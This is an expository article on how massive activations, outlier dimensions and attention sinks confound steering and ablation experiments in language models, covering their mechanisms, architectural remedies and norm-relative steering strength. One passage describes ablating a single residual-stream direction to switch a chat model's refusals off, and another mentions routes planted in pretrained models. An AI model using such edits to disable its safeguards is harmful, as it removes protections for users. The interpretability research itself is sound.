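# Massive activations and attention sinks as confounds in steering and ablation experiments

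## What are steering, ablation, massive activations and attention sinks?

Activation steering and ablation are two methods for finding out what a language model's activations do. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it turns input text into output. Steering adds a vector to these numbers while the model runs, and ablation overwrites some of them with a value meant to carry no information. In both cases, the evidence is how the output changes. If a chat model starts refusing harmless requests when a certain vector is added, that looks like good evidence that the vector has something to do with refusal.

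The strength of the evidence depends on what else the edit changed, which is a serious concern in large language models because their activations are so uneven. A handful of individual entries, called massive activations, are thousands of times larger than the typical entry. Some coordinates, called outlier dimensions, are large at many tokens. A few tokens with little meaning, called attention sinks, receive most of the attention. An edit of fixed size can therefore be negligible at one token and overwhelming at the next, and an edit that happens to remove one of the large entries can break the model.

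### The residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. In LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta with seven billion parameters, that vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (or feed-forward) block, which processes each position separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector. The vector that the layers update is called the residual stream. The practice of analysing a model by what its parts read from and write to this stream goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

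For models of the Llama type, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update that block $i$ makes at one token position as

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)), \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here $F_i$ is the attention or MLP computation, $d$ is the number of entries in the vector, and $\lVert h \rVert$ is its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The formula omits RMSNorm's learned scale for each coordinate because the next weight matrix can absorb it. Most major language models use this arrangement, called pre-norm because the normalization comes before the block. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries before rescaling.

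Written out from the start, the stream after block $i$ is the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far:

$$h_{i+1} = h_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_j))$$

Whatever a block or a researcher adds to the stream therefore stays there until a later block cancels it. The blocks receive only the direction of the stream, because RMSNorm returns the same vector if $h$ is multiplied by ten. So the effect of an added vector depends on the length of $h$ before the addition, and that length tends to grow with depth.

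An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with the key vector of every position up to and including the current one. It divides each dot product by the square root of the head's dimension to get a score. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors at those positions. Because the weights must sum to one, a head cannot reduce its total attention even when nothing in the context is relevant to it. The first token can attend only to itself, so it always gives itself a weight of one.

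After the last block, the model normalizes the stream again and multiplies it by a final matrix. This gives one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Steering and ablation experiments usually measure a change in these logits or in the text the model generates.

### Steering

To steer a model, a researcher chooses a layer, a steering vector $v$ and a coefficient $\alpha$, and replaces the layer's activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) formally defines steering as making this addition at every token position, in both the prompt and the generated text. Each steered activation then depends on the steered activations at earlier positions as well as on the vector added at its own position.

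The vector usually comes from a comparison of two kinds of text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces the method to Turner and colleagues, who took a single pair such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations on each, and used the difference. Later work averages over many examples, which gives the difference-of-means vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x)$$

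$D_+$ is a set of prompts that show the target behaviour, $D_-$ is a set of prompts that do not, and $h(x)$ is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, often the last token of the prompt. Averaging removes incidental differences in wording between prompts but keeps every systematic difference between the two sets, whether or not it is the concept the researcher had in mind. Researchers commonly compute candidate vectors at many layers and positions and then pick one, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes. A vector's operating point is the layer and strength at which it is applied.

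*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a typical recent set-up. It takes the average activation on one class of test items minus the average on the others, at layer 40 and at the point where generation begins, and scales the difference to a vector $v$ of length one. During generation it adds $\alpha v$ at every position at layer 40, where about half the network remains to act on the change. It builds the vector from half of the 100 items and tests it on the other half. The model always picks its most probable next token, so sampling adds no randomness to the comparison. A run with $\alpha = 0$ catches any drift caused by the software that serves the model, but it cannot show whether another vector of the same length would have had the same effect. Since $v$ has length one, $\alpha$ is the length of the added vector. If $v$ were not normalized, that length would be $\alpha$ times the norm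 of $v$, so coefficients from different papers cannot be compared without the norms.

### Ablation and patching

Directional ablation removes a direction where steering adds one. With $\hat r$ a vector of length one, the researcher replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

The dot product measures how far $h$ extends along $\hat r$. Subtracting that much of $\hat r$ from $h$ removes the component along $\hat r$ and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Steering shifts every token by the same amount, whereas directional ablation removes each token's own component along $\hat r$, which may be almost zero at one position and large at another. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats the more general operation, projection onto a subspace that excludes a concept, as a form of concept erasure. The best-known application is to refusal. Arditi and colleagues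 found that a single direction in the residual stream is enough to switch a chat model's refusals on or off, and Mishra and colleagues take that work as their starting point.

Other ablations target a component of the model, such as one attention head, one MLP block or one neuron. Geiger and colleagues compare them to lesion studies in neuroscience, where a deficit after damage to a region suggests that the region contributes to the lost behaviour. The rest of the model still needs an input where the component's output would have been, so the experimenter has to choose what to supply. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) surveys the options. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, drawn at random. Noise ablation adds Gaussian noise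 to the original output. Counterfactual ablation uses the component's output on a matched input that keeps most of the text but lacks the information under test. Optimal ablation, which the paper proposes, uses the constant that least damages the model's predictions, found by gradient descent. These methods can lead to quite different conclusions about the same component.

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal activity in one run with the corresponding part from another run. For example, a prompt might say that Mary and John go to a shop and Mary gives an apple to someone, so that the next word should be "John". A researcher runs the model on a second version with other names, saves the output of one attention head, and substitutes it for the same head's output in the first run. If the prediction moves towards the name from the second prompt, the head carries information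 about who receives the apple. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention and recommend using the two terms as synonyms, but usage varies. Some papers also count ablations as patching, and Li and Janson say that researchers sometimes call ablation itself patching.

### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

The term "massive activation" comes from Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They loosely define it as an entry of the residual stream whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, run on short sentences, the largest magnitude was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2 and a 99th percentile of 1.1. At most four of the layer's roughly 40,000 entries were massive, and they were always in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token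 and at the first full stop or newline. A text with neither a full stop nor a newline had only two, both at the first token. Other models of that generation showed the same pattern at different coordinates.

| Model | Two largest entries | Median | Dimensions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | first token; first full stop or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | first token only |
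| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | first token, delimiters, some words such as "and" and "of" |

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. They also hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest entry averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while ordinary entries varied by more than their average size. Sun and colleagues (2024) therefore regard massive activations as fixed biases stored in the residual stream. Setting them to zero severely damages the model's performance.

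These figures are from 2024, but the phenomenon still occurs. Sun and colleagues (2026) put nearly every token in several models' vocabularies in first position and counted how many produced massive activations. The share was 99.8% in Llama 3 8B and 99.9% in Qwen3 8B, so the first token produces them almost regardless of which token it is. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes massive activations as common to modern models of different families.

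Outlier dimensions are easy to confuse with massive activations. Dettmers and colleagues described them in 2022, when their work on compressing models into 8-bit numbers found that some coordinates of the stream are large at most tokens. A massive activation is a single number at one token and one dimension, whereas an outlier dimension is a whole coordinate, followed across the text. They also differ in scale. To count as an outlier dimension, a coordinate has to exceed a magnitude of 6, about 30 times the median in LLaMA2-7B, in more than a quarter of the layers and at more than 6% of tokens. Sun and colleagues (2024) applied this criterion to 100 sequences, required a dimension to pass on more than 90 of them, and found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None was a massive-activation dimension, so dimensions 1415 and 2533 look unremarkable at almost every token.

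That separation is clean, but it rests on two models from one family. The opposite case appeared in MAE, a vision model, where one dimension was uniformly large at every position and there were no massive activations. Older papers often use "outlier" for both. A researcher editing activations can avoid massive activations by leaving a few token positions unedited, but an outlier dimension is present at nearly every position, so a steering vector with a large entry in that dimension will overlap with it throughout the text.

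### Attention sinks

Massive activations and outlier dimensions are properties of the residual stream, whereas an attention sink is a pattern in the attention weights in which many heads, over many layers, place most of their weight on one token regardless of its meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. A common explanation is that the softmax makes the weights sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, and a token with little content is a harmless place for it.

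Su and colleagues call a token an attention sink when it receives a lot of attention but contributes little. High attention alone is not enough, since a name that answers the question at hand may rightly draw a lot of weight. Their numerical criterion, however, measures only the attention received. A token meets it if the total weight it receives from all positions exceeds the average over tokens by some large factor, 1,000 in one study they cite. Every position gives out exactly one unit of attention, so that average is always one, and no token can pass a threshold of 1,000 in a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens. Comparisons of sink counts across papers therefore need to account for the threshold and the text length.

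In ordinary models, sinks and massive activations fall on the same tokens. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that in LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the first token and the first full stop from layer 3 onwards, directly after the massive activations appear there. The usual explanation is that the massive activations cause the sinks, but one can exist without the other. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and changed only the normalization. With the standard pre-norm design, the largest activation was 3,818 and the sink ratio, a measure of how widespread sinks are, was 46.0%. Adding a normalization at the output of each block cut the largest activation to 520 but left the sink ratio at 44.7%. Replacing RMSNorm with a bounded function applied entry by entry cut the largest activation to 153, while the sink ratio rose to 61.0%. Most models in use have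 the pre-norm design, so an edit at a sink token will generally affect a massive activation as well, but an experiment that measures one does not measure the other.

### What can a change in output show?

A model may fail at a task after a researcher ablates one of its heads. Li and Janson call this deletion when the failure comes from losing information that later layers needed, which is what the experiment was meant to detect. They call it spoofing when the replacement value inserts information of its own. Later layers may then process the text as if it were a different text, or the new value may conflict with what the rest of the model has computed, making later activations incoherent because training never produced such a combination. Performance falls in these cases too, but for reasons that have little to do with the head's normal work.

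Steering raises the same difficulty. Mishra and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a steered activation almost surely doesn't match the activation produced by any prompt. Prompts are countable, so they produce only countably many activations in a continuous space, and a shifted point has probability zero of landing on one of them. The result holds for a tiny push as well as a huge one, and it doesn't establish how far the steered state is from normal or whether that distance does any harm. But it does mean that researchers can't assume a steered model is in a state that some text could have produced. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that researchers who use causal interventions generally assume the resulting states are realistic but often don't test this, even in patching experiments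 that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

Massive activations have almost the same values on every input, so patching in their values from another run should change almost nothing. Setting them to zero puts the model in a state it never reaches on its own and breaks the model. Geiger and colleagues point out that steering can act on activations that are constant across all inputs, and may then reveal a way to control the model without revealing how it computes anything. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted routes in pretrained models that ordinary text never triggers, and showed that an edit can produce the expected answer through them. A change in output after an edit may therefore show what the edited activation does in normal operation, or only how the model behaves when it receives an internal input it never otherwise gets.

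## Why do models form massive activations and attention sinks?

Massive activations and attention sinks both emerge during training, and in most models a short chain of steps connects them. An early MLP block writes a few huge entries into the residual stream at the first token. Normalization then makes that token's vector almost the same in every text, and many attention heads learn to attend to it. An edit that disturbs any of these steps can change the attention of heads unrelated to the concept under study. Researchers disagree about which steps are necessary, and some recent architectures greatly weaken them.

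### How a few entries become massive

Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the largest entries of the residual stream across the layers of a range of Llama and Qwen models. In each model, one or two early blocks add the extreme values, and one or a few late blocks add values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, these are the MLP blocks of layers 2 and 31. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the MLP block of layer 7 adds the values, and those of layers 35 and 36 cancel them. The blocks in between contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to those coordinates, so the values persist in the running sum. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also traced the onset to a single layer in several model families. They found that the MLP block generates the large values and that the normalization just before it regulates their scale.

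The MLP block in these models computes

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the normalized input, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive. Sun and colleagues found that SiLU barely changes its input at the tokens that acquire massive activations, so it can be left out of the formula there. Each output entry is then a sum of products of two linear functions of $x$, which makes it a quadratic form:

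$$F(x)_k \approx x^\top S_k\, x, \qquad S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(U_k + U_k^\top), \qquad U_k = \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. For most output coordinates, no eigenvalue of $S_k$ stands out. For the few coordinates that become massive, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the others. If $s$ is the matching eigenvector, scaled to length one, and $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $x$, then

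$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_k (s \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

The factor $d$ appears because RMSNorm gives $x$ a squared length of $d$. Sun and colleagues call such a block a directional quadratic amplifier. Squaring makes the block very selective. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosine between $s$ and a random direction averages 1/4,096, so a token whose cosine with $s$ is 0.5 gets an output about 1,000 times larger than a token in a random direction would on average. The massive coordinates all have nearly the same $s$, which explains why they become large at the same tokens and in nearly fixed proportions.

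This kind of MLP block makes massive activations grow abruptly, but they can form without it. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with a single linear layer in place of each MLP block, or with attention blocks only, the largest activations still reached 688 and 637, respectively, but built up gradually over several layers.

### Why the first token?

The amplifier responds only to inputs that point roughly along $s$. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. Sun and colleagues argue that this map pushes almost any first token towards $s$. Full stops and newlines can also move towards $s$, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

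Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested this explanation. They forced the 16th token of ordinary text to attend only to itself, then measured its sink rate, the share of all heads that give a token more than 30% of their attention on average. The rate rose from 0.7% to 84% in LLaMA2-7B and from zero to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. The token's norm also rose sharply. Giving the first token's key the positional code of a later position made little difference in most of the models.

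On texts made of one token repeated over and over, where attention has nothing different to mix in, Llama-3.2-3B developed massive activations at every position, but its attention stayed spread out. A massive activation attracts attention only if it makes a token stand out from the others.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, explain how an MLP block could recognize an unmixed token. Suppose all value vectors have length one and the same cosine $a$ with a common axis, and otherwise point in random directions. The expected squared length of their average, with attention weights $p_i$, is

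$$a^2 + (1 - a^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

The sum of squared attention weights is 1 at the first token and falls as attention spreads over more tokens. The attention output also gets shorter, because the differing parts of the value vectors cancel. In Llama-3.1-8B, the length of the first attention block's output falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 about 64 tokens later. Later MLP blocks amplify this modest difference.

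Many models also put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of every text. Peng and colleagues found that removing it lowers the first-position sink rate in Llama-3.1-8B only from 93.7% to 89.4%, with almost no difference from the third layer on. In Mistral-7B, the rate falls from 87.5% to 1.9%. They attribute this to Mistral's training with sliding-window attention, in which later tokens can no longer attend to the first one, so the model learned to rely on the BOS token. A researcher whose code drops the BOS token may therefore be studying a Mistral model with almost no first-token sink.

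### How normalization turns a massive activation into a sink

Suppose a token's hidden state in a 4,096-dimensional model has two entries of 2,600 and 1,500, while its other entries are around 0.2. RMSNorm scales the two large entries to about 55 and 32 and the others to about 0.004. The attention block then receives a vector dominated by those two entries, and because the ratio between them is nearly fixed, the vector is almost the same for any token that has them. Sun and colleagues confirmed this in LLaMA2-7B, where different tokens with massive activations have cosine similarities close to 1 after the block that creates those activations.

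A head computes a token's key by multiplying this normalized vector by a weight matrix. Because only a few of the vector's entries matter, the key is a combination of a few rows of the matrix and hardly varies between texts. The head can then learn queries that lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. Sun and colleagues found this arrangement in heads with a sink, while in heads without one, the fixed key was no closer to the queries than other keys were. Heads also need enough dimensions to keep the fixed key apart from the rest. Cutting the head dimension from 128 to 8 in models trained from scratch lowered the sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.1%. Their sink ratio is the share of heads that give more than 30% of their attention, on average, to one token in the first half of a 64-token text.

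GPT-2's sink forms differently. The model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and its queries include a learned bias that is the same for every token. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that the first MLP block turns the first position's vector into massive activations, and that the query bias raises the score of any key that contains them. Average attention to the first token fell from 0.563 to 0.251 when they removed the query bias, and to 0.367 when they cut the connections from the three largest massive-activation coordinates to the keys. Cutting the connections from three random coordinates had no effect. Many models with strong sinks have no query bias, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains all sinks.

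### What are sinks for?

One explanation is that a sink lets a head do nothing. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the BOS token otherwise. The BOS token has the smallest value vector in the text and the apostrophe has the largest, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

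Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks also serve to limit how much tokens mix. Without that limit, many layers of averaging across positions could make the tokens' representations too similar to tell apart. A change at one token spreads to others through successive layers of attention. Attention to the first token does not pass on changes at later tokens, because the first token cannot attend to them. When the researchers replaced a word such as "greatest" with "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model without the BOS token.

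That test is also hard to interpret, because removing the BOS token can break a model. When Barbero and colleagues removed it from small models that had always seen BOS first in training, the sink rate fell from 90.8% to 0.05%, but the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A perturbation might spread further in a broken model for reasons unrelated to the missing sink. Their comparison of intact models of different sizes avoids this problem. Using a stricter threshold of 80% of attention, they found a sink rate of 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model, as the theory predicts if deeper models need more protection from mixing.

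Sun and colleagues instead emphasize short-range attention. Heads with sinks mostly attend to nearby tokens, and a sink lets them ignore distant ones. When Sun and colleagues counted the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0%. Barbero and colleagues found more sinks in models trained on longer texts, but they varied the maximum length and kept the early positions in training, whereas Sun and colleagues removed those positions from the loss. The two studies still partly disagree, because the sink ratio barely moved when Sun and colleagues varied only the maximum length, from 256 to 4,096 tokens. Their 13.0% may be misleadingly low, because they report measuring sinks on 64-token texts, and the models trained without early positions in the loss never had to predict anything that early in a text.

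Sinks may contribute something to a head's output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) describes sink value vectors that are small but systematically point against those of meaningful tokens, which would let the sink cancel information as well as withhold it. It also reports that the head's output is not always smallest when the sink takes all the attention. In one dimension, for example, if the ordinary tokens supply a value of 1 and the sink a value of −0.1, the output is zero when the sink gets 91% of the attention and −0.1 when it gets all of it. A head that looks inactive may therefore still write something that later layers use.

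Massive activations may have uses beyond creating sinks. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) treats large coordinates in the residual stream as a way to control scale. RMSNorm divides every entry by the same quantity, so a large entry in one dimension shrinks all the others, just as a high attention score at one token shrinks the weights of the others. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) also found massive activations in image classifiers, including two without attention, a plain multilayer network and ResNet18. They argue that a huge entry moves the activation away from the thresholds at which neurons switch on or off, so small changes to the input matter less. In the language model Pythia 160M, massive activations grew during training at about the same time as robustness to small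 changes in the token embeddings improved. Their evidence that massive activations cause this robustness comes partly from setting the activations to zero, which also sharply lowered accuracy.

### Do massive activations cause sinks?

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, argue from an ablation that massive activations cause attention sinks. In LLaMA3-8B, they omitted the first MLP block's output from the residual stream only at the BOS token. The BOS token's norm, normally about 100 times that of other tokens, stayed within a factor of two of theirs. The sink rate, normally 85% to 100%, fell to zero throughout the model.

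In the middle layers of many models, the activations appear compressed into very few directions, and this compression vanished along with the sinks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure it by stacking the token vectors into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_j$ and computing the entropy of the shares $p_j = \sigma_j^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$. In LLaMA3-8B the entropy normally drops to 0.02 bits, but after the ablation it stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits. They also prove that massive activations must produce this compression. If $c$ is the first token's squared norm divided by the sum of the other tokens' squared norms, the largest share is at least $c/(c+1)$. In a 100-token text where the first token's norm is 100 times that of each other token, one direction accounts for at least 99% of the total squared norm, however varied the other 99 vectors are. Much of the compression therefore reflects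 a single token, and an analysis of activation directions that includes that token may reveal little about the rest of the text.

Sun and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since the models they trained from scratch still formed sinks when they changed the normalization. The table compares those changes with others to the same design. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A gate multiplies attention's output by learned numbers between 0 and 1.

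| Change to the standard model | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| The same, but normalizing attention inputs only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| Bounded function in place of RMSNorm | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Separate gate for each channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
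| One gate per token | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024–4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

Sinks can be common when the largest activation is only 92, and fairly rare when it is 38,470. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks and massive activations occur together because of the standard pre-norm design.

Both results can be right, because massive activations can cause the sinks in LLaMA3-8B without being necessary for sinks in general. Ablation in a finished model shows what that model depends on. LLaMA3-8B's query and key weights developed alongside its massive activations and cannot adjust when a researcher removes them. A model trained without massive activations can learn another way to single out the first token, as the models with the bounded function did.

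The ablation also removed everything the MLP block wrote at the BOS token, including the direction of its output. After RMSNorm, the heads respond only to direction. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which increasing only a token's norm did not create a sink. The size of the massive activations matters because it lets them dominate the token's direction.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* suggests that massive activations and attention sinks usually occur together because sinks stop ordinary tokens from mixing with one another, while massive activations stop the sink token's content from leaking into other tokens. If so, a model that blocks the leak in some other way should be able to form sinks without massive activations. Consistent with this, removing the sink token's value vector brought sinks back even with massive activations fully suppressed.

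During training, attention sinks may cause massive activations, rather than the reverse. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, build on a proposal to this effect by Chen and Yao. Every later position that attends to the first token sends a gradient back to that token's value vector, so a strong sink concentrates gradients there. A gradient that passes back through RMSNorm shrinks in proportion to the size of the activation, so a huge activation would reduce these gradients. In the Pythia checkpoints that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues examined, large norms, sinks and compression all appeared together, around step 1,000 of training, so the timing does not show which causes which.

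### How much does the architecture matter?

The most thoroughly tested remedy is gated attention. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, replace the output $Y$ of each attention head with

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

where $X$ is the block's normalized input, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix and the sigmoid $\sigma$ gives numbers between 0 and 1. A head can now do nothing by closing its gate, with no need for a harmless token to attend to. Average attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. The gate also improved the models. In a 15-billion-parameter model it lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76, more than other ways of adding a similar number of parameters, and it allowed training at learning rates that made an ungated model diverge. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses this design.

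The effect of gating depends on the gate's design. Sun and colleagues nearly eliminated sinks with a separate gate for each head or channel, but a single gate shared by all heads left a sink ratio of 31.2%. A gate that ignored the input left a sink ratio of 42.2% and a largest activation of 1,922. These differences may explain why *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* describes gating as removing massive activations while largely preserving sinks.

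Another approach changes the softmax so that a head's weights no longer have to sum to one. Adding 1 to the denominator gives

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{1 + \sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

where $z_j$ is the score of token $j$. If all scores are very low, all weights are close to zero. With a learned sink parameter, each head learns its own value in place of the 1. Su and colleagues report that the version with a fixed 1 cut first-token attention from 65% to 3.3%. Softpick, which replaces the softmax with a rectified function, removed both sinks and massive activations. Kiya and colleagues cite Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's gpt-oss as signs that major developers now care about reducing these phenomena.

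Extra normalization mainly affects massive activations, as the table shows, so norms look ordinary while sinks remain strong. Findings differ on whether a model can do without RMSNorm altogether. Sun and colleagues saw no loss in perplexity with the bounded function, but *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports that removing normalization harms performance or stability. Peng and colleagues deliberately strengthened the sink by reserving some dimensions of the residual stream for the first token. The sink formed earlier in training, and results were comparable to those of gated attention.

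Researchers therefore have to measure the size of the confound in each model. Even without a gate, it varies widely. In models that Kim and colleagues trained with the Pythia-410M architecture, the first token received only 8.4% of attention and the largest activation was 320. A gate reduced these to 1.3% and 67. The confound can also vary between layers of the same model. Peng and colleagues note that in models that combine sliding-window and full-attention layers, only the full-attention layers have a first-token sink. New models still have sinks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the attention method in the released model MiniMax-M3, where each query selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens to attend to. Nearly every query selects the same early block, so the software has to divide the work on some blocks among many processors.

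## How should the strength of a steering intervention be measured?

Later blocks receive only the direction of the residual stream, so the strength of a steering vector depends on how far it turns the activation, which its length alone doesn't determine. Researchers therefore need to measure the vector relative to the activations at the layer and tokens where they add it. The size of the effect depends heavily on the layer and strength, so researchers also need to choose these using separate data from the data they report results on.

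### Norms grow with depth

In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the norm of the residual stream at ordinary tokens grows steadily by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or about fivefold in total. Many other models also have long stretches of exponential growth, although the norm falls with depth in some EleutherAI models. The first token does not follow this steady growth, because its norm jumps in the early layers.

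At least part of the growth comes from the weights. In GPT2-XL, the weights that attention heads use to write to the stream grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. A plausible reason is that a block cannot easily erase what earlier blocks wrote, because normalization removes the stream's length from the block's input. It is easier to write new information at a slightly larger scale, which makes the old information relatively smaller.

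A steering vector of fixed length also shrinks relative to the norm of the residual stream in later layers. In GPT2-XL, a vector whose length is half the stream's norm at layer 5 is only a tenth of the norm at layer 41. A researcher who tests one coefficient at every layer is therefore testing a much weaker intervention late in the model than early. If the late layers then seem unresponsive, the cause may be that the coefficient was not scaled to the norm at each layer.

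Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, avoid a fixed coefficient for this reason. They expected that one value would be negligible at some layers and overwhelming at others, and would not carry over between the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models they were comparing. They instead scale the vector to each token's own norm:

$$h' = h + \rho\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v$$

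Here $\hat v$ is the steering vector scaled to length one, and $\rho$ is the relative strength. Setting $\rho = 0.2$ adds a vector one fifth as long as the activation, at any layer of any model.

### From relative strength to rotation

The relative strength determines the rotation once the starting angle $\varphi$ between $h$ and $\hat v$ is known. The addition turns the activation by an angle $\theta$ and changes its length as follows:

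$$\tan\theta = \frac{\rho\sin\varphi}{1+\rho\cos\varphi}, \qquad \frac{\lVert h'\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert} = \sqrt{1+2\rho\cos\varphi+\rho^2}$$

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. The formulas then reduce to $\tan\theta = \rho$ and a length ratio of $\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$. RMSNorm rescales the longer vector to the standard size, which multiplies the original content by $\cos\theta$.

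| Relative strength $\rho$ | Rotation | Length after addition | Original content left after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.005 times | 99.5% |
| 0.25 | 14° | 1.03 times | 97% |
| 0.5 | 27° | 1.12 times | 89% |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 times | 71% |
| 2 | 63° | 2.24 times | 45% |
| 4 | 76° | 4.12 times | 24% |

For small $\rho$, the rotation grows in proportion to $\rho$, while the length grows only by about $\rho^2/2$, so weak steering is almost pure rotation. At very high strength, every steered token's activation points along $\hat v$, and the next block receives nearly the same vector at each position regardless of the text.

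When the activation and the steering vector are not perpendicular, adding and subtracting the same vector rotate the activation by different angles. If an activation lies at 60° to $\hat v$, adding a vector of relative strength 1 turns it by 30°, while subtracting that vector turns it by 60°. A comparison of coefficients +1 and −1 may then show a stronger effect for −1 simply because the activation turned twice as far.

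### Why the average norm misleads

A common shortcut is to measure the average norm at a layer and set one coefficient from it. Massive activations make this risky. Take a 20-token prompt in LLaMA2-7B, where the two massive activations at the first token are enough to give it a norm of about 3,000. Suppose that each of the other 19 tokens has a norm of 30. The average is then

$$\frac{3000 + 19 \times 30}{20} \approx 180$$

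which is six times the norm of an ordinary token. A researcher who wants a relative strength of 0.5 would add a vector of length 90. If it is perpendicular to the activations, it turns the ordinary tokens by 72° instead of the intended 27°, and the first token by less than 2°.

The error also depends on prompt length. With 200 tokens and one sink, the average falls to 45, only 1.5 times the ordinary norm. Coefficients set on short prompts would therefore be much stronger than those set on long ones, even at the same layer of the same model. A root-mean-square average is worse still, at about 670 for the 20-token prompt. The median is 30 in every case.

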